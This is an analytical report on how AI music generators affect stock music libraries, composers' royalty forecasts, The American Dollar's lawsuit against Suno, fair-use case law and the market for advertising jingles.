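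Artlist has gone further towards replacing composers. Artlist's *Get the perfect AI plan for you* lists a plan with up to 110 generated songs a month for $11.99, or 11 cents each if the customer uses all the plan's credits on songs. The available models include Lyria, Google's music generator. Artlist still sells its stock catalogue, but its price guide now lists the AI plans first, and the cheapest AI plan costs more than the cheapest music plan. Its plans for large companies also include legal indemnification, a promise to cover certain legal claims against the customer.

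Envato, which sells subscriptions to music, templates and pictures, includes a generator called MusicGen in its most complete individual plan but not in any enterprise plan. Envato gives no reason, but it may be because large companies worry more about copyright.

Photographers could sell AI images themselves on the stock image website that Goldberg and Lam studied. Artlist and Envato instead let customers generate music directly, which leaves no role for an outside seller. A composer can't make up for lost downloads by learning to use Suno if the library's customers can generate their own tracks.

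Epidemic Sound instead presents its human-made catalogue as an advantage. In its annual report, the company argues that AI-only companies can't offer the legal certainty that big brands need. This is a sales argument, but it has some basis, because Universal and Sony were still suing Suno in August 2026, even though Suno has since built its current models in partnership with Warner, BMG and Believe.

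### Small contributors

A library can grow while most of its composers earn less. Epidemic Sound's *Our subscriptions* claims that its artists earn more than $60,000 a year on average and that its top earners make more than $200,000. A few high earners can raise the average well above what most composers earn. If ten composers earned $200,000 each and forty earned $25,000 each, the average would be $60,000. The average also leaves out composers the library has never taken on.

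On marketplaces that accept work from thousands of people, composers' earnings depend on how the company divides its revenue. Envato charges subscribers extra for AI tools and does not share that revenue with contributors. It still divides revenue from the basic subscription according to which items customers use. If a video maker generates a track but downloads a template, the template's author gets paid and no composer does. Composers' share could therefore shrink even if Envato kept all its subscribers and raised its prices.

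Envato pays contributors when an AI tool starts from their work. It gives the example of a customer who uses AI to edit a photograph from the library, which it counts as a normal licence.

Changes in commission can cut sellers' income as much as lost sales can. Envato moved everyone who sells on its older marketplaces to a flat 50 percent share on 1 July 2026, according to PureThemes, a company that sells website themes there. PureThemes calculates that a top seller's income from a $79 theme fell by 43 percent, from $58.62 to $33.50. If the best-selling composers on AudioJungle, one of these marketplaces, had the same terms, their share of a track with an item price of $20 would have dropped from $17.50 to $10. Composers on lower rates would lose less, and those already getting half or less would lose nothing.

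The income of a composer affected by this change could fall steeply in the summer of 2026 even if they sold the same number of tracks. The new terms would have caused that fall, and AI generators would have contributed only if competition from them was the reason for the new terms.

In 2024, Envato asked its composers to accept or decline an offer to license their music to AI services. In a thread on its forum, *Audio authors*, one composer complained that the details were hidden and that the offer "looks like a scam". The composer also asked who would help if somebody generated a similar track, registered it first and then filed a copyright claim against the original. Such a claim could block a small producer's income from tracks that are still selling.

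In a lawsuit, the duo The American Dollar reports an 80 percent fall in its licensing income, the most dramatic figure from a small producer. Epidemic Sound's rising revenue is consistent with this, since customers may have been leaving independent producers for cheap subscriptions as well as for AI.

### The forecast that AI will take 60 percent

PMP Strategy's *Study on the economic impact of Generative AI in Music, and Audiovisual* (2024) predicts that fully AI-generated music will account for about 60 percent of music libraries' revenue by 2028, the most widely quoted prediction for these libraries. It also predicts that 24 percent of music creators' revenue will be at risk.

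CISAC, the international confederation of collecting societies, paid for the study. The consultants describe their view as independent, but CISAC says it commissioned the work "to show the enormous value that copyright works bring to Gen AI companies". It published the results with a call for governments to regulate AI and make sure creators are paid. CISAC had therefore decided what the study should show before it saw the numbers, though that does not make them wrong.

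PMP Strategy interviewed about 50 people in the music and audiovisual industries between July and September 2024 and held workshops with CISAC's members. The firm developed and checked its assumptions with the collecting societies and CISAC's team. It judged that the use of AI for background music was still limited at the time, so the forecast rests on what people expected customers to do.

To estimate the market for AI music, the consultants took the size of each part of the music market in 2023, projected it to 2028 from past growth, and multiplied the result by the share they expected AI to have. They arrived at €16 billion a year, of which €10 billion would come from ordinary streaming services, €5 billion from business customers and €1 billion from new services for generating and sharing music.

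The forecast AI share of 60 percent is rounded up from 57 percent, a weighted average for all music that businesses use in films and programmes, on social media, in public places and in advertising. If €5 billion is 57 percent of that market, the whole market would be worth about €8.8 billion. Epidemic Sound, which calls itself the world's leading company in its field, had revenue of about €165 million in 2025, less than 2 percent of that total. Because the forecast covers much more than music libraries, it gives little information about them in particular.

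The figure is also a share of revenue, so the loss of revenue from human-made tracks would depend on how the total changed. If a library earned 60 percent of its revenue from generated tracks and its total revenue doubled, its revenue from human-made tracks would fall by 20 percent. If the total stayed the same, the fall would be 60 percent. A library like Artlist might do well in either case, because it would sell both kinds of music.

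PMP Strategy did separate new spending from switching in its forecast for consumer streaming. It expected about €10 billion of AI streaming revenue in 2028 to replace revenue from human-made music, and €1.4 billion to be new. It also expected AI to take about 5 percent of streaming revenue in 2025, so this part of the forecast is easier to test than the figure for libraries.

### What the 24 percent measures

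The loss to creators comes from a separate calculation. PMP Strategy projected how much collecting societies would collect for music creators if AI did not exist, and multiplied this by the share it expected AI to take:

projected royalties without AI × estimated loss rate = royalties at risk

If a loss of €4 billion is 24 percent of the total, the total is almost €17 billion. The study's chart shows €16 billion for 2028, and 24 percent of that is €3.8 billion, which rounds to €4 billion.

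The same chart starts from about €10 billion in 2023. After the predicted loss, creators would receive about €12 billion in 2028, a fifth more than in 2023 before adjusting for inflation. So "24 percent at risk" means that creators would earn 24 percent less than if royalties had grown by nearly 10 percent a year for five years, not 24 percent less than they earn now.

The result depends heavily on this growth rate. If royalties without AI grew by 5 percent a year, they would reach only €12.8 billion. At the same loss rate, creators would then lose €3.1 billion, which is less than in the study, but the €9.7 billion they had left would be slightly less than they had in 2023.

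CISAC also quotes a cumulative loss of €10 billion over five years. If collections grew steadily from €10 billion to €16 billion a year, societies would collect about €67 billion over that period, so the cumulative loss is about 15 percent. This is a smaller proportion than the loss of €4 billion a year represents, because the losses start small.

The loss rates differ by type of royalty:

| Source of royalties | Expected loss by 2028 | Where AI music would replace human music |
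|---|---|---|
| Digital services | 30% | Social media, mood playlists, online video and games |
| Television and radio | 22% | Background music in cheaper programmes |
| Live and background music | 22% | Shops, shopping centres and restaurants |
| CDs and video | 21% | Video games |

These rates come from the interviews and workshops, so any total calculated from them is a rough estimate. If the overall rate were 12 percent instead of 24, the loss in 2028 would be about €1.9 billion.

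The rate for television looks particularly doubtful, because many broadcasters pay a fixed yearly sum whatever they play. Composers of background music could lose a lot of income while total royalties from television hardly changed. By contrast, a chain of shops that plays only generated music might be able to drop its licence.

### What the forecast leaves out

PMP Strategy counted only fully AI-generated music as a threat to creators' income. The study treats AI-assisted tracks as human work, so its results exclude drummers and singers who lose bookings to such tracks. The consultants acknowledged that the line between assisted and generated music is unclear, and they did not try to estimate AI's contribution to human works.

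For music, they also counted only royalties paid through collecting societies. They added estimates of upfront payments for film and television creators, but decided that society royalties were a large enough part of music creators' income to represent the whole. The music figures therefore exclude a jingle writer's composition fee, a session player's wages and the buyout that a library pays for a track.

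The omission matters most for composers of stock music. Composers usually leave public performance rights to a collecting society, but Epidemic Sound owns these rights for its tracks. The 24 percent therefore excludes the upfront payments it makes to composers, even though PMP Strategy expected buyers like Epidemic Sound's customers to switch to AI in the greatest numbers.

The forecast loss of 24 percent is probably too low for composers who earn society royalties from library music, if the rest of the forecast is right. It is an average over all songwriters and composers, including those who write hit songs. PMP Strategy expected AI to replace library music at a high rate and to do much less harm to expensive commissioned scores. If library composers receive only a small share of all royalties, a 50 percent loss for them would barely change the average.

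The forecast also assumed that existing conditions would continue, but some have changed. Suno now has licensing partners and download limits, and it has said it would retire its older models. These changes might slow the spread of generated music or make it more acceptable to cautious businesses. Licensing could also bring creators some new income, which the study did not subtract from their losses.

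### The GEMA and Sacem study

The German and French collecting societies, GEMA and Sacem, commissioned a similar study from Goldmedia, a German consultancy. According to GEMA, Goldmedia concluded that AI puts 27 percent of creators' revenue at risk in the medium term, with a cumulative loss of €2.7 billion for the two societies' members by 2028.

This figure is close to CISAC's 24 percent, but it is not strong independent support for that estimate. Both studies relied on interviews and market projections, and collecting societies paid for both. GEMA and Sacem also belong to CISAC. If industry experts shared the same fears, two studies that interviewed them would reach similar numbers whether or not those fears were justified.

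Unlike PMP Strategy, Goldmedia had a survey, with more than 15,000 responses from members of the two societies. Of the respondents, 35 percent had already used AI, rising to 51 percent among those under 35. The survey is more useful for learning how musicians work than for measuring lost income, because the respondents were about 5 percent of the societies' combined membership and people who feel strongly about AI were probably more likely to answer.

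GEMA's announcement also describes one survey result in two ways. In the first, 71 percent of respondents believe AI will deprive them of income and threaten their future. In the second, from Goldmedia's managing director, Klaus Goldhammer, 71 percent worry that AI could contribute to musicians no longer making a living. The second claim is much weaker, and neither gives the number of respondents who had lost work.

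### The forecasts against results so far

Two of the developments that PMP Strategy expected in libraries are visible: Artlist and Envato now sell generated music, and Adobe offers audio generation alongside its other creative tools. PMP Strategy also expected libraries to use AI to enlarge their catalogues and reduce prices, but subscription prices have stayed about the same. Epidemic Sound says that its catalogue is human-made, so fully generated tracks can account for hardly any of its music revenue. Its customers' spending was growing again in 2026.

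Epidemic Sound is only one company, and the forecast could come true without every library selling generated music. If a customer cancels Epidemic Sound and joins Suno, Suno records the AI revenue and the library loses revenue. Epidemic Sound's growth shows that such cancellations have not outweighed new business, but not how many customers went to a generator without ever trying a library.

Total royalties have not obviously collapsed either. GEMA called its results for 2025 "excellent" in a challenging market. But its membership has grown from more than 90,000 at the time of the Goldmedia study to more than 100,000, so higher total collections would not necessarily mean more money for each member. The forecasts also predicted slower growth rather than an immediate fall, so one good year does not refute them.

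Total royalties respond slowly to changes in the stock music market and can hide them. Concerts and hit songs can raise a society's income while royalties for background music fall, and fixed licences delay the effect of any change in what broadcasters play. A better test would compare trends in the royalties societies pay on library tracks, separately for established composers and newcomers, with trends in royalties for music that generators can't easily replace.

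## The American Dollar's lawsuit: an 80 percent fall in licensing income

The American Dollar is an instrumental duo from New York that has licensed its music for films, television and adverts. On 12 May 2026 the duo's company, Poseidon Wave Media, sued Suno for training on the duo's recordings without permission. According to the company's *Complaint and Jury Demand for Damages for Copyright Infringement* (2026), the duo's licensing income has fallen by nearly 80 percent since Suno's launch. Poseidon Wave Media had dropped the suit by mid-August, and no court is known to have examined the figure.

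### The duo's business

John Emanuele and Richard Cupolo met in high school and formed the band in 2005, while they were in college. They have since written 236 pieces, about 11 a year, none with lyrics. One piece can take several months. Some are ambient, with little or no percussion, and others are fuller "cinematic" pieces with drums and guitar.

The duo has lived mainly on licensing and streaming since about 2009, and licensing used to bring in the most. Warner Brothers licensed its music for a film, Activision for a video game, and Apple, Colgate and the makers of Yeti coolers for national advertising campaigns. The music also appeared in programmes such as *CSI: Miami* and *Keeping Up with the Kardashians*. These placements helped listeners discover the band, so lost licences could eventually reduce its streaming income too.

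One would expect other customers to leave before these big brands, which run the greatest risk in using music that rivals can copy. The duo may also have had many smaller customers, but the complaint doesn't break down the duo's income. It gives no yearly totals, fees or number of licences, and it names no customer that replaced one of the duo's tracks with a generated one.

### Suno's defence and the end of the case

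Poseidon Wave Media asked for an injunction and up to $150,000 for each work infringed, or $35.4 million if all 236 works qualified. Under US law, a copyright owner who chooses these statutory damages doesn't have to prove how much income it lost. The 80 percent figure would have mattered more in the argument over fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent.

Suno's arguments in other cases suggest how it would have defended itself. In October 2026 it answered a second suit by the major labels, which concerned 60,202 recordings. PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026) reports that Suno admitted taking training audio from YouTube but claimed fair use, and accused the labels of misusing their copyrights. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno sued by Poseidon Wave Media* reports that, in a class action by independent artists, Suno argued that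 its output does not "contain anything like a sample" of existing recordings.

Music Business Worldwide's *Jamendo drops its copyright infringement lawsuit against Suno* reported in August that the duo's case was dismissed with prejudice, so Poseidon Wave Media can't bring the same claim again. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (2026) lists the dismissal as voluntary. Plaintiffs often agree to such terms when they settle, but neither source gives a reason for the dismissal.

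On 20 October the company sued Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX image and video models, over the same 236 works. PayAuthors' *Music company Poseidon Wave Media sues Black Forest Labs* (2026) describes the Suno case as still open, but this conflicts with both earlier reports and is probably a mistake. FLUX only began generating video with sound in July 2026, so it can't have caused the fall in income that the duo reported in May.

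### Did the fall begin when Suno launched?

Poseidon Wave Media describes "a clear line of demarcation" in its revenue at Suno's public launch, but several dates could count as the launch. Suno released a test version in July 2023, at first through the chat service Discord, and Microsoft added Suno to its Copilot chatbot that December. Version 3, released on 21 March 2024, could generate tracks of up to two minutes, and Suno called it its first model capable of "radio-quality" music. Version 3.5 raised the limit to four minutes ten weeks later.

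If the duo's income fell sharply in July 2023, Suno is unlikely to have been the cause. By the company's own account, its early models were not good enough for radio, and few producers of national adverts were looking for music on Discord, where Suno offered them. Hollywood's writers had been on strike since May, and the actors joined them in July. Much American film and television production stopped until the autumn, which removed a good deal of the demand for music.

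The evidence against Suno would be stronger if the fall began in the spring of 2024 and steepened as the models improved. Even then, the fall would probably lag behind the models' releases, because producers often agree licences well before a film or campaign comes out. The complaint gives no monthly or quarterly figures to show when the income fell. It also describes version 4 as still in development, although Suno had released version 5.5 two months before the duo sued.

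### Other explanations

Several other changes could have reduced the duo's income. Cheap subscription libraries were already competing with single licences before 2023. The duo's catalogue was also getting older, and the placements listed in the complaint may be old, since *CSI: Miami* ended in 2012 and *Keeping Up with the Kardashians* in 2021. Music supervisors, who choose music for films and programmes, may have switched to newer acts.

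Licensing income can also depend on a few large deals. At the prices on PRS for Music's 2025 rate card, a hypothetical duo might earn £50,000 a year, with £39,825 of it coming from three worldwide adverts. Losing those adverts would cut its income by about 80 percent, even if every other customer kept buying.

The duo's accounts and its former customers could help separate these explanations:

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
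|---|---|
| Suno | Former customers used Suno tracks instead, and losses grew after each better model |
| Other generators | Former customers used Udio or another service, and some returned or moved to Suno after Udio disabled downloads in October 2025 |
| Subscription libraries | The decline began before 2023, and former customers now have library subscriptions |
| Fewer productions | Former customers made fewer films and programmes, and licensing recovered when production did |
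| Advertising cuts | The same advertisers ran fewer campaigns or paid lower fees for all music |
| Ageing catalogue | Income from old tracks fell while income from recent ones held up |
| Loss of a few large deals | A handful of missing licences accounts for most of the fall |

The most useful record would be a list of every licence since about 2018, with its date, buyer, track, use and fee. Records of enquiries that did not lead to a licence would also help, since they show which buyers considered the duo and then went elsewhere. In a trial, the duo could also have asked for Suno's logs of prompts that named the band, to see whether paying users had requested imitations and downloaded them.

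The complaint describes only the duo's own prompts. Emanuele subscribed to Suno in September 2024 and asked for songs that sounded like particular tracks by the band. A request based on "Age of Wonder" produced "Echoes of Wonder", which the duo says has the same kind of piano, echo and gradual build. Such tests don't show that any customer made similar requests. They may help to show what Suno trained on, but many ambient tracks share these features and the complaint reports no comparison with bands outside the training data.

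Even if Suno caused the whole fall, the figure would be weak evidence of how musicians in general have fared, because those who lose the most income have the most reason to sue.

### A worked example of the loss

A comparison with similar musicians would give a better estimate than the duo's income alone. As an invented example, suppose a large group of instrumental acts earned an average of 100 from licensing in the year before generators arrived and 20 three years later, while the average for comparable acts with singers fell from 100 to 60.

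If generators had left the singers' market alone, and instrumental income would otherwise have followed the same path, the instrumental acts should have earned 60. They earned 20, so the loss is 40 out of an expected 60:

(60 − 20) ÷ 60 = two thirds

The 80 percent fall in licensing income includes a 40 percent decline that would have happened without AI generators. An act that used to earn $100,000 a year would therefore lose an estimated $40,000 a year to generators, not the full $80,000.

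This is a difference-in-differences estimate. In points, the loss is 80 − 40 = 40, but proportions are safer when the groups start from different incomes. If the singers' income had fallen from 50 to 30, also a 40 percent fall, subtraction would give a loss of 80 − 20 = 60 points. Applying the 40 percent fall to the instrumental acts still gives an expected income of 60 and a loss of two thirds of that.

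The estimate could still be too low or too high. Suno also generates singing, so the comparison group may have lost work to it. If singers would have earned 72 without generators, the expected instrumental income is also 72, and generators caused a loss of 52 out of 72, or 72 percent. But subscription libraries probably compete more with ambient instrumentals than with songs. If they would have reduced instrumental income to 40 without generators, then generators caused a loss of only 20 out of 40, or 50 percent.

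Buyers may also shift spending between the two groups. An advertiser that saves money by generating its background music might spend it on a well-known song, which would raise the singers' income and make the instrumental loss look too large. The loss would look too small if acts that give up licensing drop out of the data, because the remaining instrumental acts will tend to be the more successful ones.

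Researchers could check whether the two groups' incomes had moved together for several years before 2023, and compare tracks of similar age and use. They would need many acts, since one large advert can change a single duo's income for a year. Even a good estimate would measure the combined effect of all generators, and researchers would need customers' own records to separate Suno's effect from Udio's.

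### Market dilution and fair use

US courts weigh four factors to decide whether copying was fair use: its purpose, the nature of the copied work, the amount copied, and the effect on the work's market or value. Lost licensing income is relevant to the fourth factor. Copyright owners increasingly argue that AI companies harm them through market dilution, in which large numbers of new AI works lower the value of the works used in training.

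Complete Music Update's *Suno sued again* (2026) describes a narrow and a broad reading of this argument. On the narrow reading, which AI companies favour, harm counts only when an output competes with the particular work the company copied, as when a new song samples an old one and competes with it for listeners. On the broad reading, harm also counts when outputs compete with a whole category, such as instrumental music.

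An agency that asked Suno for an imitation of "Age of Wonder" and used it instead of the original would come close to causing the narrow kind of harm. But most users who need background music probably ask for something like "slow, hopeful piano". If the resulting track replaces a licence from the duo, only the broad reading of harm clearly covers the loss. The duo did not claim that Suno's outputs infringed its copyrights, and US law allows people to imitate the sound of a recording as long as they don't copy the actual sounds.

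The narrow reading would have been a serious problem for the duo even with perfect income data. Suno says it trained on millions of recordings. Without these 236 works, it could almost certainly still have generated ambient piano music, and the duo would have lost nearly as many customers. Music generators may therefore have cost the duo most of its income, with almost none of that loss caused by the copying of its own works.

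The broad reading largely avoids this problem by considering all the copied instrumental music together. Without that music, Suno might have been much worse or arrived years later. Suno could reply that a generator trained entirely on licensed music would also compete with the duo, and that copyright does not protect anyone from competition as such. The strength of this reply depends on how good a generator Suno could have built from licensed music.

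### What courts and the Copyright Office have said

The US Copyright Office published a report on AI training in May 2025, before the main rulings on generative AI. It concluded that some training may be fair use and some may not, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*. The Office also supported the broad reading of market harm but acknowledged that this was uncharted territory. Its opinion does not bind the courts.

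Two federal judges in California disagreed about dilution the following month. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a case about training AI on books, the judge compared the authors' complaint to objecting that teaching children to write well would lead to more competing books. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge called dilution the true harm from such training, as Fenwick's *Two Federal Courts Rule That Reproduction of Books to Train LLMs* explains.

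Meta still won, because the authors had no evidence of that harm. The judge found Meta's use highly transformative, meaning it gave the books a very different purpose. The authors therefore had to win decisively on market harm, according to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026). Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026) advises that future plaintiffs will need economic evidence of dilution and indirect substitution. The American Dollar's 80 percent figure was some evidence of harm, but a comparison with other musicians would have made it much harder to dismiss.

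Music publishers had already faced a similar problem in a case over song lyrics. In March 2025 a judge refused to order Anthropic to stop training on the lyrics while the case continued. Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) reports that the publishers had shown no lost deals or worse terms in their existing licensing markets. A named advertiser that had replaced the duo's music with a Suno track would have been that kind of evidence. The court in the lyrics case heard arguments on fair use on 30 October 2026, and the judge called Anthropic's arguments "slippery", according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

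In the latest appeals ruling, on 29 September 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit held that the AI company Ross Intelligence had not made fair use of material from Westlaw, a legal research service owned by Thomson Reuters. Ross had used Westlaw's summaries of legal points to train its research tool. Madigan (2026) argues in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that the decision threatens companies that make generative AI. Madigan was writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners.

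The decision supports the duo's argument less than that title suggests. Jahner (2026) noted before the hearing, in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, that Ross's tool did not generate new works and competed with Westlaw more directly than chatbots compete with books. A court can reject that kind of copying without accepting the broad reading of dilution. The ruling also doesn't bind the federal courts in New York, where the duo sued, or in Massachusetts, where the major labels are suing Suno.

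In April, the same appeals court had sided with a defendant whose website republished building standards. The outcome depended on the standards body's failure to prove that the website was taking its customers, according to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*.

No US court has yet decided whether Suno's training was fair use. In the labels' first case, the deadline for motions that could decide the question without a trial is 9 April 2027. Suno has asked the court to pause the second suit until there is a fair use ruling in the first, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026). A Munich court ruled against Suno in July 2026 over works represented by GEMA, but German law has no general fair use defence, so that ruling is little guide to the American cases.

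### Universal's two messages

The major labels use the dilution argument against AI companies, but Universal also assures its investors that people rarely play AI music on streaming services. Complete Music Update points out that these positions are hard to reconcile. If few people play AI tracks, the tracks can't be taking much of the royalty pool. Suno could use Universal's assurances against the label in court.

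Both positions can be true. The fourth factor covers potential markets as well as existing ones, so Universal could argue that a small loss today will become a large one. But that would be a forecast, and the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* lost for lack of evidence.

This difficulty largely does not apply to instrumental licensing, because a customer can license generated music instead of a musician's track even if the generated music gains no listeners on Spotify. A video editor also may not care who made the background music, whereas a singer's fans will rarely accept a generated substitute.

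Other independent artists have made the licensing argument in a class action in Illinois. Their complaint lists sync licensing and library and production music among the markets where Suno competes with them (Loevy & Loevy, 2025). Suno (2026) asked the court to dismiss the case or transfer it to Massachusetts.

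## Advertising music and jingles: what buyers generate and what they still commission

No one has counted the jingle commissions that composers have lost to AI. Agencies don't publish how they choose their music, and composers may never hear about a job if nobody asks them for a demo. The evidence comes from a few campaigns, one large agency group's deal with an AI company, surveys by companies that sell AI tools, and experiments on how listeners react to AI music.

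### From brief to broadcast

An advert's music starts with a brief. In WBUR's *Why you can't get that jingle out of your head* (2026), Jon Aldrich, who teaches jingle writing at Berklee College of Music, says clients tell the composer what the music should achieve, what it must mention and how many seconds it can last. The composer then submits a demo. Meanwhile, an editor often cuts the footage to an existing recording as a temporary track. Once the client has chosen the music, musicians and singers record the final version. The advertiser may then need shorter versions for social media and variants for other regions, with different languages or shop names.

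A generator can replace someone at each of these stages, but some losses are much larger than others:

| Stage | What a generator can supply | What musicians may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Demo | Several polished sketches in an afternoon | The demo fee and the chance to win the job |
| Temporary track | Music that fits the first edit | Usually nothing, since editors borrow this music |
| Final music | A complete recording | Composition, production, licence and session fees |
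| Short versions | A new ending for a 6- or 15-second cut | Fees for editing or re-recording |
| Local variants | New words to the same tune | Singers' session fees |

Temporary tracks matter more than they appear to in the table, because clients get used to them. A client who gets attached to a hit song used as a temporary track usually can't afford to license it, so the agency still has to find other music. If the editor generated the temporary track with AI, the client can keep it.

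Composers can use generators too. Cary Reich, who has written jingles for 40 years, made a demo for WBUR's programme *On Point* within a couple of days. Reich sang it over an instrumental by Cody Doss and said a studio version would need a different singer. Reich could have replaced both Doss and the studio singer with a generator.

### Popeyes and D'Addario

On 10 July 2025, McDonald's brought back its Snack Wrap, and the fried chicken chain Popeyes responded with "Wrap Battle", a minute-long rap video mocking its rival. TechRadar's *Popeyes drops AI-powered diss track against McDonald's, and the results are hilarious* reports that the filmmaker PJ Accetturo scripted the campaign and used Suno for the track, which other people helped refine. Google's video generator, Veo 3, produced the visuals. The work took about three days, and the reports don't give its cost.

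Reviewers disagreed about the result. TechRadar found it hilarious, the Daily Dot reported that some viewers were unimpressed, and Mashed's *Popeye's First AI-Generated Commercial Backfired Instantly* called the clown terrifying. They were judging the whole video, so their reactions don't show whether the generated music helped or hurt.

Popeyes, which had sales of more than $5.7 billion in 2024, could easily have paid a composer and a rapper, but it might not have found them, approved a song and filmed a video in time to answer McDonald's. It also advertised the song as the first AI diss track, so a human-made song would have lost part of the joke. Without AI, Popeyes might therefore have run a different advert, or none, instead of commissioning music.

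In 2024, the seafood chain Red Lobster released 30 AI songs about its cheese biscuits, more than most restaurants would have commissioned for a side dish. *Generative AI-Enabled Music Generation in Marketing and Consumer Response* (Iversen, 2026) found that most comments praised either the songs or the biscuits.

The guitar string maker D'Addario says it used AI music unintentionally. In the summer of 2026, guitarists accused the company of using Suno in a video for its new electric guitar strings. According to Guitar World's *D’Addario admits generative AI was used in controversial string demo video*, D'Addario denied this and published the track's session file from the recording program Logic. Commenters pointed out that the file didn't match the finished track. The company then blamed AI mixing and mastering tools, but these adjust the sound of a recording and could not have changed the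 melody and tempo.

D'Addario finally admitted that someone had used Suno Studio to "regenerate the original track". The company said it had received false information about where the music came from. MusicRadar's *We got this wrong… We do not support AI-generated music* notes that the admission confirmed what many people online had suspected from the start. D'Addario now requires its employees and creative partners to disclose any use of generative AI.

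The person who supplied the track seems to have made an original version first, so D'Addario may well have paid a musician. If so, AI did some of the musician's work, but D'Addario still commissioned the track. The case also shows that an advertiser can be wrong about its own music, so surveys that ask marketers whether they use AI can get wrong answers.

### Local jingles and a paint company's advert

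Most of Reich's clients are local businesses. Reich told WBUR that the big money in national jingles used to come from payments each time an advert ran, but that many companies now pay a flat rate for a whole campaign. One client, Terry Ho, wanted a song that would persuade his grandchildren to dip their broccoli in his Yum Yum Sauce. Reich wrote 30 seconds of lyrics built around the product's name. For online adverts, Reich likes to sing the client's name at the start, before viewers can skip.

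Local jingles are probably more exposed to AI than national ones. A garage needs its name and slogan set to a tune that people remember, and has little reason to care if a garage 500 miles away uses something similar. The owner can pay Suno $10 for a month and type in the words. Aldrich doubts that AI would ever write a line like "Yum, yum, yum, yum", but AI doesn't have to if the customer supplies the lyrics. Reich, whose living depends on such customers, said AI is "getting scary".

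Local radio stations often make adverts for the businesses that buy airtime, so they could put generated jingles on air without an agency. Radio Ink's *AI Misuse May Be Leading To Radio Ad Underperformance* reports that stations are exploring AI for this work. It also describes a study by yaman.AI, which scored local radio adverts in 108 American markets between February and July 2025. More than 60 percent fell below the company's standard for effectiveness. That figure covers locally produced adverts in general, so it provides little evidence about AI and even less about music.

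In the autumn of 2024, Iversen tested generated music in a real advert for Imparat, a small paint company in Hamburg. He made two 15-second animated clips that differed only in their music. One had a "chill melodic lofi beat" from Suno, and the other had a similar track from Pixabay, a website that offers free music. Each clip ran on Facebook and Instagram for ten days with a budget of €10 a day.

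| | Suno track | Pixabay track |
|---|---|---|
| Times shown | 23,055 | 29,625 |
| Clicks | 206 | 246 |
| Clicks per 100 showings | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Cost per click, if each budget was fully spent | 49 cents | 41 cents |

The difference in click rates could easily be due to chance, but the test was too small to show that the tracks were equally good. The margin of error runs from about 12 percent fewer clicks per showing with the Suno track to 28 percent more. The Pixabay version got more clicks for the same budget because Meta showed it more often. Some viewers probably had the sound off, which would make any difference between the tracks harder to detect.

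Imparat did not hire a composer for either version, and its alternative to Suno was free. Composers had already lost the work on adverts like this one before generators arrived. Nobody sings the company's name in either track, so the test also can't show whether a generated jingle works as well as one by Reich.

Iversen also ran a listening test in which 41 people in Germany rated three instrumentals without knowing who or what had made them. Suno, Stable Audio (a generator from Stability AI) and a professional producer each made one from the same brief, which asked for a happy summer hip-hop beat to advertise a drink. Overall, Suno's track scored 3.42 out of 5, the producer's 3.27 and Stable Audio's 2.73, but the gap between Suno and the producer was not statistically significant. Listeners thought Suno's track matched the brief much better than the producer's, but they found the producer's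 much more creative.

The rules favoured Suno because Iversen chose the better of its two attempts, while the producer could not ask questions or revise the track. Advertising composers normally do both, and much of their fee pays for this work. The comparison also used only one track from each source, so a different producer could have changed the result.

### WPP and Stability AI

Large agencies instead want generators to make many pieces of music that all sound like the same brand. The British advertising group WPP bought amp, an agency that designs sound identities, in April 2023. WPP (2023) named Mastercard and Mercedes-Benz among amp's clients. In March 2025, WPP invested in Stability AI as part of a partnership that WPP (2025) said would strengthen its in-house production.

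Stability AI released Stable Audio 2.5 in September 2025 and presented it as the first audio generator built for large companies, according to RightsTech's *Stability AI’s enterprise audio model cuts production time from weeks to minutes* (2025). Stability AI is working with Amp to develop products for brands, and WPP offers the model to clients worldwide through its software platform, WPP Open.

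Stability AI can train its audio model further on a company's own sound library, so new tracks resemble the brand's existing music. The model generates up to three minutes of music in less than two seconds of computing time. A user can also supply a recording and choose where the model continues from. An agency could use this to give a 60-second piece a new ending after 15 seconds, or to turn a brand's melody into music for a shop.

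Under this arrangement, somebody still has to create the original sound, and amp employs people to do so. The work most at risk is the later shorter cuts, seasonal versions and music for each new market. A composer might keep the first commission but lose the repeat business. Since British composers normally keep their copyright, a brand would probably need their permission to train a model on their music, though a composer who accepted a buyout may have no say.

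Some of this music would be new rather than a replacement for a composer's work. Stability AI cites research by the polling company Ipsos that only 6 percent of adverts use a sound identity. If that is right, most advertisers do not already use a composer for this purpose. Neither WPP nor Stability AI has said how many clients use the model or how much less they now spend on musicians. The claim that production falls from weeks to minutes comes from the company selling the model.

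Legal safety may be the main attraction for large brands. Stability AI says it trained the model on fully licensed music, whereas Suno is still fighting the labels in court. But *Generative AI in Music, Film & TV* (Schomer, 2026) lists a lawsuit that the musician Jerry Anders filed in December 2025 against Stability AI and AudioSparx, the library that supplied training music for an earlier version of Stable Audio. The case was still in progress in March 2026. Brands may also be giving up some quality for this safety. Stable Audio came last in Iversen's listening test, although he used a version from before the WPP deal.

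### What advertisers still pay people for

Romeo Bingham, a 26-year-old caregiver from Tacoma, Washington, with no musical career, wrote the best-known jingle of early 2026. Bingham posted the five-second song about Dr Pepper on TikTok in December 2025, and it got more than 100 million views. Dr Pepper paid an undisclosed amount for the song and a licence to use it, and put it in an advert during the college football championship on 19 January. Bingham has since left caregiving to write jingles and has worked with Hyundai and the coconut water brand Vita Coco.

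Dr Pepper could have generated a similar tune in seconds, but it was buying a song that millions already knew and a story they liked. Few composers can sell that, and Steve Karmen, who wrote Budweiser's and Nationwide's best-known jingles, told WBUR that such a success is "not the basis of a business".

Composers of original jingles were competing with pop songs long before Suno. Karmen, who left the trade almost 20 years ago, thinks the traditional jingle is already dead, and he blames advertisers' preference for famous songs, not AI. Reich mentioned a client who had paid over $40,000 for the right to record its own version of a song and use it in one city for a year.

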